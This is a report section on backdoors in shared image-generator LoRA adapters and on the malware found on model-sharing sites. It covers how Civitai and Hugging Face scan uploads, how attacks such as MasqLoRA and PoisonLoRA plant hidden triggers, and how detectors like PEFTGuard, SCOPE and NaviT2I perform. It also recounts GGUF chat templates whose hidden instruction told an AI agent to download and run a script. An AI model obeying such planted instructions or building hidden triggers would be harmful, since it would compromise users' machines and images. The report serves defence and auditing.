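Researchers made all the backdoored models described so far for their own tests. To reach strangers, a backdoored model would normally have to go through a sharing site such as Civitai or Hugging Face. Both sites check uploads, mostly for malicious code and prohibited content, but these checks reveal little about what a model has learned.

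### How a fine-tune reaches its users

People can publish an image LoRA on Hugging Face through a form. A 2024 version of the form, *Upload your LoRA weights*, has fields for a name, the base model, a brief description, the activation words and some example images. The site turns the answers into a public page, where visitors learn only the activation words that the maker chose to disclose. For example, SameeraBharadwaja's page for *LoRaTrialModel* lists "Summarize" as the activation word, next to a few lines of code that load the base model and then the LoRA.

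On Civitai, each release of a model has its own record. According to *Model versions*, a Civitai page for programmers, the record includes the base model, activation words, preview images, download count and number of approvals. The page's example is an SDXL-type checkpoint with 215,627 downloads and 13,828 approvals. Another field shows whether users can run the model in Civitai's online generator without downloading it.

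Many uploads are merges of earlier ones. In October 2026, for example, a Civitai user published *ClearPalette ANIMA*, a checkpoint made by merging five checkpoints and two LoRAs. The user links to all seven in the description. This is good practice but voluntary, since the record format in Civitai's documentation has no field for a model's ingredients.

Users train 868,069 LoRAs a month on Civitai, according to a case study cited by Chen and colleagues from Runpod, a vendor that rents out graphics processors. This figure includes LoRAs that were trained but never published. Civitai's documentation mentions private training results, and the number that strangers can download is probably much smaller. On Liblib, Chen and colleagues counted 261 new LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a month in the summer of 2025, though that covers only one ageing base model. The most popular LoRAs on these sites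 have hundreds of thousands or millions of downloads. Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories in late November 2026, but these include models of every kind.

### What the two sites check

The entries on malicious code, file formats and hashes come from the sites' own documentation. Those on moderation come from researchers and journalists.

| Subject of the check | Civitai | Hugging Face |
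|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Virus scan and pickle scan, with a result for each file | Malware scan of every file, list of functions that pickle files import, outside scanners |
| File format | Recorded for each file, along with numerical precision | LoRA form accepts safetensors, pickle-based files and several others |
| Duplicates | Six kinds of hash for each file, and hash matching against reposts | Outside the documented security scans |
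| Preview images | Automated scanners and human review | Outside the documented security scans |
| Prohibited content | Rules include a ban on models of real people | Rules include a ban on models designed for cyberattacks |

The checks for malicious code exist largely because of pickle, a Python format that was long the default for PyTorch models. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program follows in order to rebuild an object. These instructions can import and run functions, so a file can start a program on the user's computer while it appears to be loading weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a scan that reads the instructions without running them, lists the functions the file would import and highlights suspicious ones. The site also runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that doesn't cover pickle exploits on its own. The page warns that the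 scan is not foolproof and leaves users to decide whether a file is safe. The page is old and still calls safetensors experimental, so the current system may well do more.

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. If the scan finds an unsafe file, visitors see a warning, and the documentation advises the owner to remove the file. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. The documentation menu also lists scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Civitai also offers a ClamAV scan for model files, according to its *ModelClamScan*.

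*SafePickle* (2026) reports that these scanners often flag harmless models, partly because most of them look only at a file's imports. They can also miss malicious files. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that no scanner detected a malicious test file the company uploaded to Hugging Face.

Even a perfect scanner for malicious code would not detect a backdoor in a model's weights. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says that the company's Xray product first flags models that run code while loading, then checks whether that code is malicious. Its list of supported file types omits safetensors, which is reasonable for a tool that looks for code. Some commercial tools appear to have a wider scope. The sample report in Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models* has a heading for "Backdoor Threats" beside those for code execution, but it lists no findings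 under that heading.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so Civitai can recognise a repost. Chen and colleagues found that both Civitai and Liblib use hash matching to prevent reposting, not as a safety measure. Hash matching can still help users with safety, because anyone can send Civitai up to 100 hashes in one request and get back the records of the matching models, which can show that moderators have taken a model down. A user could check a large folder of old downloads this way in minutes. But the check only identifies files that Civitai already has on record, and a merge made from one of them has a different hash.

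Moderation depends heavily on what an uploader shows and writes. A preview image shows the result of a prompt the uploader picked. Labels also matter, as *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found for language models. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or to generate malicious code. In October 2026 it removed one whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use, but left up others that their makers promoted for similar purposes. A site that enforces its rules this unevenly on openly labelled models is unlikely to notice one whose function is hidden.

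### Why safetensors blocks code but not backdoors

Safetensors removes the danger of pickle because its files contain no instructions to execute, only a short header followed by the weights, according to the security company OPSWAT. The header gives the shape and data type of each tensor, or array of numbers.

For example, the $B$ matrix of a rank-8 LoRA for one of Stable Diffusion's widest layers holds 10,240 numbers, which take up 20,480 bytes at two bytes each. The header gives the matrix's shape, its number type and the position of those bytes. The loading program copies them into memory as numbers and never runs them as commands. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the program also refuses a file whose declared tensors do not fill it exactly. An attacker therefore cannot append a program after the last tensor.

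All of these checks examine the file's format. They confirm that there are 10,240 numbers of the right type in the right place, but they would accept almost any values for them. A clean LoRA and a backdoored one that adapt the same layers at the same rank can have identical headers and file sizes. They differ only in their values, and both sets of values are valid. Finding out what the values do requires running the model on suitable prompts or analysing the weights.

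The word "safe" in the format's name refers to loading the file. Visitors to a download page could easily think it means more than that, especially since Civitai's page for the ClearPalette merge shows "SafeTensor" together with a "Verified" time. "Verified" probably refers to the file scans, and it would look the same on a file with a backdoor.

### Malicious code in shared models

Attackers use model-sharing sites, and most recorded cases involve program code. According to *SafePickle*, 95% of the malicious models observed on Hugging Face are pickle-based.

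In the largest recent search, on 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which together had 2,428 downloads by the following day. All five held language models in GGUF, a format for running such models on personal computers. In two of them, the attacker had appended a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer remotely.

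The other three had a hidden instruction in the chat template, a small script that formats the conversation before the model reads it. When a certain phrase appeared in the user's message, the instruction directed an AI agent to download and run a script. The phrase worked much like a backdoor's trigger, but the attacker had put the response in readable text, where a scanner could find it, instead of training it into the weights.

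Despite its size, this scan provides effectively no evidence about weight backdoors in image generators or their adapters. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories (about 7%) contained GGUF files. The tool that Düzgün presents with the results looks for poisoned templates and hidden bytes. It does not test what a model has learned, so it would pass a LoRA with a weight backdoor as clean.

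Hugging Face acted quickly and had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). But an identical copy of one malicious file was still available that day on Ollama, another site that distributes language models, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

An earlier campaign reached many more people. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small versions of the language model Qwen2. They had over 32,000 downloads. If users allowed a repository's Python code to run, it mined cryptocurrency on their machines. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the attack. After the site removed the first accounts, 19 new repositories appeared within days.

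The most popular repository in that campaign had 28,412 downloads but did not contain a working model. Users who treat a download count as a sign of quality would have been misled. Automated systems may account for many of the downloads, and Antipov notes that the count does not equal the number of infected servers.

Users of image generators faced a related risk through the Diffusers library. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, describes three flaws that Zafran Security made public in July. The library is supposed to refuse to run a repository's own code unless the user allows it. The affected versions made this check separately from loading the code, so a crafted repository could pass the check and still run its code. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have helped, because the code was in a different file. Mascellino does not report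 any attack that exploited these flaws.

None of these cases involved a backdoor in the weights of an image adapter. The campaigns involved language models or imitations of them, and the Diffusers flaws would have let an attacker run code without changing any learned behaviour.

### Openly abusive adapters

The best-documented harm from image adapters comes from models that openly imitate real people. People have published many such LoRAs and other models, and others have used them to make sexual images of the person without consent. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to produce the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes an earlier change, in which Civitai stopped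 makers from earning money with such content, made it harder to find, and banned self-harm content and several categories of sexual content.

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich collected data from Civitai and found that the site had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban. A journalist then used their list to look for copies elsewhere, and 404 Media published the result as *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If all 5,000 were on the list, people had re-uploaded roughly one in ten of the deleted models to Hugging Face alone. Hugging Face did not respond to the journalist's questions.

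This evidence is much stronger than the evidence on backdoors because it consists of tens of thousands of actual files that strangers could find and download, and concerns identifiable victims.

Another safety programme targets known forms of abuse. Civitai made its *Safety by Design* commitments on child sexual abuse material in April 2024 and reports on its progress every three months (Portnoff, 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*). A site with limited staff has plenty of visible abuse to deal with before it looks for hidden functions.

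### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

A limited search of news coverage found no documented case of a backdoor in the weights of a publicly shared image fine-tune. The only backdoored adapters known to have been on Civitai and Liblib are those that Chen and colleagues uploaded privately for their tests and then deleted. Sources the search didn't cover, such as user forums or technical papers, may contain reports of others.

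How much this silence should count depends on the chance that somebody would have noticed a backdoor and reported it. Call that chance $d$. If nobody reports a case, then

$$\text{odds after the silence}=\text{odds before}\times(1-d),$$

where the odds compare "backdoored adapters are in circulation" with "there are none". Suppose someone starts at even odds. If $d$ is 0.9, silence lowers the probability that such adapters exist from 50% to about 9%. If $d$ is only 0.2, the probability falls to 44%, and the person has learned almost nothing.

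For most backdoors, $d$ is probably low. The sites' documented scans do not test learned behaviour, and users can easily mistake an unwanted logo for an accident. People who buy a secret key also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Mining programs like those in the cryptocurrency campaign occupy a processor and contact outside servers, so they leave traces that security companies know how to look for. Even so, Pluto Security discovered the campaign's first wave only because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. An adapter that adds a brand of shoe to some pictures would not leave the traces that mining programs do.

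The lack of reports makes conspicuous backdoors with everyday triggers unlikely in popular adapters. A popular LoRA that produced violent images in response to a common phrase would soon draw complaints, so $d$ is probably high for such backdoors. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against backdoors that insert subtle advertising, are in obscure adapters or rely on secret keys.

### Should hidden triggers be a priority?

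Those who want the sites to act now can argue that the attack takes few resources and that nothing seems to stop it. Chen and colleagues' private uploads passed the standard checks on Civitai and Liblib, but they make no claim about delayed rescans, later moderation or user reports. A public adapter would be subject to all three, though none would help much unless someone first noticed the hidden behaviour.

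Waiting for the first confirmed case is also risky, because a site can delete a file but not the copies on users' computers, on other sites or inside merges. Copies of the deepfake models and the file on Ollama remained after the originals were removed. Defences also take time to develop, and some security companies have already started. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. This work shows that the company considers the threat plausible, but it is not evidence of actual attacks, and a firm that sells security products has a reason to take new threats seriously.

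The argument against giving hidden triggers priority is that attackers gain less from them than from malicious code. Malicious code can take over a computer, steal passwords or earn money directly. Pluto Security estimated that the main wallet in the Qwen2 campaign received about $5,000. A weight backdoor in an image generator can only change pictures, so the attacker doesn't benefit until someone believes the false image, follows the link or buys the product.

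Another weakness of selling secret keys is that people who want prohibited images can often find an adapter that openly offers them, so they have little reason to pay for a hidden one. So far, the makers and users of banned models seem to have preferred moving them to another site, which is easier than hiding a function and keeps the models easy to find. If the large sites all began to enforce similar rules, openly abusive adapters could become scarce, and concealment would become more attractive.

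On balance, the record supports putting malicious code and openly abusive adapters first, since both already have victims, but without ignoring hidden triggers. A site could start small, for example by testing a sample of popular adapters for triggers, and adjust its effort to what it finds.

Chen and colleagues contacted the safety teams at Civitai and Liblib twice, sending summaries of the attack and working examples. Both sites acknowledged the findings, but neither gave a detailed plan for dealing with them. The sites may have taken steps without announcing them, since companies often keep security measures private. Hugging Face was not part of this exchange because Chen and colleagues tested only sites that specialise in image generation.

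Software flaws can be reported and fixed through a routine that has no equivalent for a LoRA with a learned backdoor. Mascellino reports that Zafran notified Hugging Face of the first two Diffusers flaws on 19 March 2026, and that the corrected version came out on 1 May, 43 days later. Each flaw has a public identification number, and users can protect themselves by installing the new version. A backdoored LoRA has no single faulty line to correct, and a site that deletes the file has no update to send to the people who already use it.

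Chen and colleagues recommend that the sites test adapters for abnormal behaviour in an isolated environment, scan weights for signs of tampering and record which models went into each merge. Merge records would also be useful for problems other than backdoors. If Civitai stored a merge's ingredients in a searchable field, it could find models built from an adapter that it had banned for imitating a real person. The records would be incomplete because makers could leave ingredients out, but the site could start keeping them without first finding out how common hidden triggers are.

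## Detecting a backdoored fine-tune

What a defender can learn about a suspect fine-tune depends on what they can see. A sharing site has the weights of an uploaded adapter, but not the prompts that would trigger a backdoor. An auditor can also load the adapter and test prompts, but there are far too many to test them all. The operator of an online generator sees the prompts that users type, which may include the trigger.

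Researchers have built defences for each of these situations, but often designed them for other problems, such as language-model adapters or older attacks on whole generators. They have tested only some of these defences on LoRA backdoors, and there is even less evidence on textual inversion and DreamBooth backdoors.

### Reading the weights

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to label an adapter clean or backdoored from its weight changes. The check does not require loading the adapter into a model, guessing a trigger or knowing what the adapter is for. Sun and colleagues built 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for language models and report accuracy near 100% in most tests. The classifier also detected backdoors from attacks and adapter types missing from its training set.

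Chen and colleagues tried the same method on image LoRAs. They trained the classifier on 200 clean adapters and 200 that contained their own attack, PoisonLoRA, then tested it on 100 others, half of them clean. In one test, the poisoned adapters had the same targets as those in the training set, and in another they had new targets. The researchers also varied which of the attention layers' query (Q), key (K) and value (V) matrices the classifier could read.

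| Matrices read | Accuracy, known targets | False alarms, known targets | Accuracy, new targets | False alarms, new targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, K and V | 82% | 36% | 68% | 64% |
| Q and K | 84% | 32% | 78% | 44% |
| K and V | 76% | 48% | 62% | 76% |
| Q and V | 84% | 32% | 72% | 56% |
| K only | 84% | 32% | 78% | 44% |
| V only | 84% | 32% | 74% | 52% |
| Q only | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The false alarm rates follow from the other results. In every setting except the last, the classifier caught all 50 poisoned adapters, so its only mistakes were clean adapters it flagged. An accuracy of 84% on 100 adapters therefore means it flagged 16 of the 50 clean ones, a false alarm rate of 32%. With so few clean adapters, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 46%.

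When the classifier was given only query matrices, it labelled every adapter clean. This is plausible because in cross-attention the queries come from the image, while the keys and values come from the prompt. A change tied to particular words is therefore more likely to show up in the key and value matrices.

The classifier still caught every poisoned adapter when the target was absent from its training data, but it flagged many more clean adapters, so a site that deployed it would mostly have trouble with false positives. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an attacker could probably evade it by choosing a new target. The test also used only one family of attacks, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise how PoisonLoRA adapters are made. Testing it on MasqLoRA adapters, which are trained differently, would show whether it had learned anything more general.

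### The cost of false alarms on a large site

Half the adapters in that test were poisoned, which is nothing like a real sharing site. If a share $\pi$ of all adapters is poisoned, and a detector catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, the chance that a flagged adapter is really poisoned is

$$P=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In the balanced test, with $\pi=0.5$, $r=1$ and $f=0.32$, 76% of flags are correct. If instead 1 in 10,000 adapters were poisoned and a site scanned 868,069 of them, the number Civitai users reportedly train in a month, the detector would flag all 87 or so poisoned adapters and about 278,000 clean ones, so only one flag in 3,200 would be correct.

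Nobody has measured the real share of poisoned adapters, so the 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption. If it is right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the flags to be correct. Showing that a detector achieves this rate would take a test on roughly 30,000 clean adapters with no false alarms.

Better detectors exist for language models, but they do not solve the problem. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses simple statistics, such as how much of an adapter's strength lies in a few directions. On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for one language model, it reached 97% accuracy with a false positive rate under 2%. If a 2% rate carried over to image LoRAs, the site in the example would still have about 17,000 false alarms. CrowdStrike published its two-stage detection method on 16 November 2026, but this is a vendor's account of its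 own work, and it is not evidence that the method would find a backdoor in an image generator.

By the same arithmetic, checks for common problems produce a much higher share of correct flags. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 221,304 Civitai models in which 33,804, or about 15%, were flagged as targeting real people. If a detector for such models had a 32% false alarm rate and full recall, about 36% of its flags would be correct, which human moderators could work with.

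A scan of the weights is therefore most useful for deciding which adapters to give a further check that takes more time and compute. That check has to involve prompts.

### Comparing phrases before and after loading

Lyu and colleagues propose "systematic semantic probing", in which an auditor looks for phrases whose encodings have moved suspiciously far apart. The check is based on their own attack, MasqLoRA, which moves the encoding of "cool car" away from "car" and towards the target.

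The auditor first measures the similarity between "car" and "cool car" in the base model, then repeats the measurement with the LoRA loaded. The difference is

$$D=\text{sim}_{\text{base}}(\text{car},\text{cool car})-\text{sim}_{\text{LoRA}}(\text{car},\text{cool car}).$$

A benign car adapter may shift both phrases a little, but they should stay close together. For illustration, if their similarity started at 0.95 and the attack turned "cool car" into an exact alias of a concept whose similarity to "car" is 0.6, $D$ would be 0.35. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Lyu and colleagues saw a sharp drop at the trigger word in both the text encoder and the denoiser, while a benign LoRA stayed close to the base model.

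An auditor who does not know the trigger would have to try the adapter's main concept with many common words. Lyu and colleagues expect attackers to prefer frequent words over rare symbols, which makes the list manageable. Comparing text encodings takes far less compute than generating pictures. But Lyu and colleagues demonstrated the drop on a trigger they had planted themselves, and they report no detection rate or false alarm rate.

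The method fits MasqLoRA better than other attacks. A secret key would probably not be on a list of common words. If a LoRA leaves the text encoder unchanged, as is usual for FLUX.1, the encodings do not change, so the auditor has to measure inside the denoiser. A benign adapter can also fail the test if its maker gave an ordinary word a new meaning and forgot to disclose it.

Liu and Zhang's TokenScanner has wider coverage because it checks the whole vocabulary. At its slowest reported speed of 3.4 seconds per adapter, scanning all 868,069 LoRAs in the example would take about 820 hours, excluding loading time. At that rate, one or two machines could almost keep up.

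### Searching for the trigger

Chen and colleagues tested how hard it would be to recover a trigger by trial and error. Their program starts with 20 short prompts and generates images from each, with and without the LoRA. It scores a prompt higher if the LoRA's images look alike but differ from the base model's, and if the base model's own images are varied. It then swaps, adds and removes words in the best prompts and repeats the process for 200 rounds. With ten images per prompt from each model, the search generates up to 80,000 images for one LoRA.

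They ran the search on two backdoored versions of a fantasy-landscape adapter, one targeting a logo and the other a phishing link. Neither run found the exact trigger after more than 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. The best prompt for the link adapter produced broken text that resembled a web address, which would make an auditor suspicious. The best prompt for the logo adapter produced people in casual street clothes, although it contained no words about clothing. This is a much weaker clue, because street clothes would not normally suggest tampering.

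The program's scores are also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues treat high scores as evidence of a backdoor, but they report scores only for the two poisoned adapters. Any style LoRA makes images that resemble one another and differ from the base model's, so a clean one might also score high.

This search is too slow to use as a general scan. Running it for 24 hours on each of the 278,000 adapters flagged in the earlier example would take 6.7 million processor-hours, or a month of work for about 9,300 processors. A day of computing is reasonable for a single popular adapter that somebody has complained about.

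### Recovering what an adapter has learned

Chen and colleagues also cite *Uncovering activation keys in the dark*, a submission to ICLR 2026 on revealing the concepts that image LoRAs have learned. Qiu and colleagues pursue the same goal with SCOPE, a method that does most of its search without generating images.

SCOPE exploits the fact that a LoRA reacts more strongly to some inputs than to others. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, splits a weight change $\Delta W$ into separate input directions $v_j$, each with a strength $\sigma_j$. The size of the LoRA's response to an input $z$ is then

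$$\lVert \Delta W z\rVert^2=\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j^{T}z)^2.$$

A prompt whose encoding aligns with the strongest directions produces the largest response. SCOPE takes the top two directions in each layer that takes text as input and searches for combinations of words that match them. It then generates images for a shortlist of prompts with and without the LoRA, using the same starting noise. It selects a prompt whose images differ from the base model's and resemble those from the other shortlisted prompts.

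The method was good at revealing subjects that an uploader had not disclosed. Qiu and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the images it found and reference images of the hidden subject. Across adapters for real people, invented people and anime characters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average distance was 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best competing method that also received no hints. A method that was given pictures of the subject also did worse, at 0.183.

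Detection was harder but still worked when a LoRA's training captions used an arbitrary string as the activation word instead of a readable name. The average distance rose from 0.129 to 0.252, still below the 0.3 that Qiu and colleagues accept as a match. They also trained LoRAs to spread their strength more evenly over many directions, which should make the search harder. Of the LoRAs that still produced their subject after this training, only 4% escaped detection.

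However, none of these adapters contained a backdoor. SCOPE searches for the one concept that dominates an adapter, and in a backdoored style LoRA this is probably the advertised style. The search could correctly identify that style and still miss the hidden response. Qiu and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not show that an adapter is benign, and that adapters with several strong concepts may need repeated searches. The method is better suited to detecting a LoRA of a real person that the uploader has disguised as something else.

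A site that already knows which concept it is looking for can use PAIA, a program presented in *What Lurks Within?* (2025), to check whether a fine-tuned generator has learned that concept. PAIA compares the generator's denoising behaviour with the base model's. In tests on 320 purpose-made models and 690 from a public sharing site, it was over 90% accurate.

This check could also miss a backdoor. PoisonLoRA's task injection only links a secret key to something the model can already draw. If the checker names that content directly, the model may respond much as it did before the attack, because the attack changes only how it responds to the key.

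### Catching the trigger as someone types it

An online generator has an advantage over all these methods because it does not have to guess the trigger. Any prompt that sets off a backdoor contains the trigger, so the service only has to recognise it.

Early defences of this kind were based on the assumption that a trigger takes over the whole picture. T2IShield (2024) looks for a word that makes the attention patterns of the other words unusually alike. Fine-grained prompt screening (2025) examines more closely how each word affects the main objects in the prompt.

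*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, ICCV 2025) explains why the older assumption often fails. In models with backdoors from Rickrolling the Artist and VillanDiffusion, removing an ordinary word from a triggered prompt hardly changed the model's internal state. The assumption fails for BadT2I (work also led by Zhai) and EvilEdit, where removing a word did change the internal state, because these attacks change one part of the scene and leave the rest to the prompt. This agrees with the *BackdoorDM* benchmark, where EvilEdit kept far more of the scene than Rickrolling the Artist did.

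Zhai and colleagues therefore look at how much each word matters. Their method, NaviT2I, replaces one meaningful word at a time with a blank token, runs the denoiser and compares its internal activations with those for the full prompt. For an attention layer or another linear layer $\ell$, the difference is

$$\delta^{(\ell)}(c,c')=\frac{1}{N_\ell d_\ell}\big\lVert A^{(\ell)}(c)-A^{(\ell)}(c')\big\rVert_1.$$

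Here $c$ is the full prompt, $c'$ is the prompt with one word blanked out, and $A^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's output, an array of $N_\ell$ by $d_\ell$ numbers. The formula gives the average absolute change in these numbers. NaviT2I adds up the changes over the layers, using a similar formula for convolutional layers. If one word has a far larger effect than the others, NaviT2I treats the prompt as containing a trigger.

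The check is fast because it needs only the first denoising step. Zhai and colleagues show mathematically that the prompt has most of its influence early in generation. They also switched prompts partway through, so that the trigger was present for only some of the 50 steps. Whether the backdoor activated depended on the prompt used first, even when that prompt covered fewer steps. The check takes 7% to 14% as long as generating the image, whereas the earlier defences make generation take two to five times as long. Its detection scores were on average about 20% better than those of the best earlier method.

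Zhai and colleagues demonstrate the early effect on four attacks. One of them, VillanDiffusion, can use a LoRA, but the four do not include MasqLoRA, PoisonLoRA, or the textual inversion and DreamBooth attacks of Huang and colleagues. The method may work well on MasqLoRA, since blanking out the word "cool" should change the image from a cat back to a car. It could also wrongly flag harmless LoRAs. A style adapter's activation word is supposed to change the whole picture, so it might look just like a trigger unless the operator tells the program to expect it.

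Neither team behind the LoRA attacks tested these defences. Lyu and colleagues argue that checking prompts is too slow for auditing adapters before release, which is fair but does not rule out using such a check during generation. Chen and colleagues dismiss T2IShield as applicable only to pixel-level diffusion, which seems inconsistent with its purpose of defending text-to-image models. They also reject prompt screening because they think it requires knowing more about the attacker than a defender realistically could.

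A service that handled a million prompts a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them would interrupt 10,000 legitimate requests daily. To reduce these false alarms, it could record each flagged word with the adapter in use and act only when the same pair kept recurring. A real trigger in a popular adapter would be flagged repeatedly, while random errors should be scattered over many words.

### Protecting an honest adapter from its users

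*LoRAShield* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses almost the reverse of the backdoor problem. It considers someone who publishes an honest LoRA, perhaps of their own face, and does not want strangers to use it for sexual or defamatory pictures. The potential victim is the owner, and the potential attackers are the people who download the file. Jiahao Chen is the lead author of both this paper and PoisonLoRA.

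Before publication, the owner tells the site which concepts to block. The site then edits the LoRA so that the cross-attention layers treat a blocked concept like a harmless one, while a penalty keeps the remaining weights close to the original. The edit needs no training pictures, takes about 14 seconds and uses 0.23 gigabytes of memory. Earlier methods that remove a concept from a whole generator take between six minutes and more than eight hours.

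PoisonLoRA's task injection is very nearly the mirror image of this edit, and it needs about the same time and memory.

The protection would not reliably stop a backdoor, because someone has to name the unwanted concept, and a moderator facing a hidden trigger usually knows neither the trigger nor the target. Blocking the concept's plain name might also leave a second route through the key intact. Once an investigation had identified a trigger, a site could perhaps use a similar edit to restore the word's ordinary meaning, but this would need testing, and deleting the adapter would be simpler.

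### What users can do now

The simplest way to test a downloaded LoRA is to generate pictures with and without it, using the same prompts and starting noise. The right prompts to test are the ones the user normally types, because a trigger they never type won't affect their pictures. The test can still miss a trigger that comes up only occasionally, and it is poor at revealing subtle targets, such as a logo on one shirt in twenty, which looks like chance. It also misses secret triggers known only to the attacker, which matter if the user plans to merge the LoRA into a model and publish the result.

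If a strange picture appears, the user should save the prompt, the seed that fixes the starting noise and the list of loaded files before changing anything. If several adapters are loaded, the user should then remove each in turn and regenerate the picture. *Four Failed Experiments in LoRA Attribution*, a software developer's blog post, describes trying quicker ways to find the responsible adapter, but they all gave wrong answers, and only removing each adapter in turn was accurate. With four adapters, this takes five pictures per seed, including the original.

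In a split backdoor such as *LoRango*, removing either half makes the target disappear, so this test would flag both adapters. The user should then load each one alone. If neither produces the target, the combination is responsible.

A user can also narrow down the trigger by removing words from the prompt one at a time. NaviT2I essentially automates this process. The user can then report a specific prompt, seed and file name, which are much more useful to a moderator than a complaint that an adapter seems odd.

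These comparisons are harder with a complete checkpoint because it has no adapter to switch off, and inspecting its vocabulary can reveal only backdoors that use new tokens. Keeping a base model from a trusted source and adding only small files to it makes later investigation much easier.

### What sites can do now

Sites could check the most popular adapters first. A weight scan with a 32% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 320 of the top 1,000. Running Chen and colleagues' trigger search on each of these would take about 7,700 hours, or about a month on eleven processors. This would leave less popular adapters unchecked, including any that someone later merges into a popular one.

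The isolated tests that Chen and colleagues recommend should use the strengths people normally choose and include the adapter's activation word, since one of the link backdoors rarely worked without it. A site with an online generator could take the other words in its test prompts from users' real prompts, after removing names and private details. These tests would still miss most secret keys, because people who buy the keys can run the adapter at home, so the keys would rarely appear in the site's prompts.

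Sites that train LoRAs for their users could also check whether the captions match the pictures, since they have both during training, while a finished file contains neither. They also control the training method. MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA rely on special losses or direct edits to the weights, which a standard training service does not offer, and ordinary training on false captions rarely succeeded in Lyu and colleagues' test. A label stating that the site trained the file and that nobody has changed it since would therefore be some evidence against a backdoor. It would not rule out logo backdoors, which Jang and colleagues planted through ordinary LoRA training.

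Merge records would help a site trace models derived from a bad adapter. They would be most complete if the site's own merging tools automatically wrote the hashes of the source files into each new file. For merges made on a home computer, the site would still depend on users to report the source files honestly.

Watermarks might fill some of the gaps. *LoRA-Key* (2026) describes an ownership mark for image LoRAs and reports that it can survive further training and combination with other adapters. If a maker marked a LoRA and someone published an undeclared merge of it, the mark could reveal the connection, but it would not show whether either file was safe. An attacker who trained a new adapter to imitate the marked one, as in concept hijacking, might not copy the mark.

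Testing adapters one at a time also misses backdoors that need two. A site could test the pairs that its users load most often and those that a maker recommends using together. It would still miss rare pairs, combinations that people load only on their own computers, and any backdoor split over three adapters.
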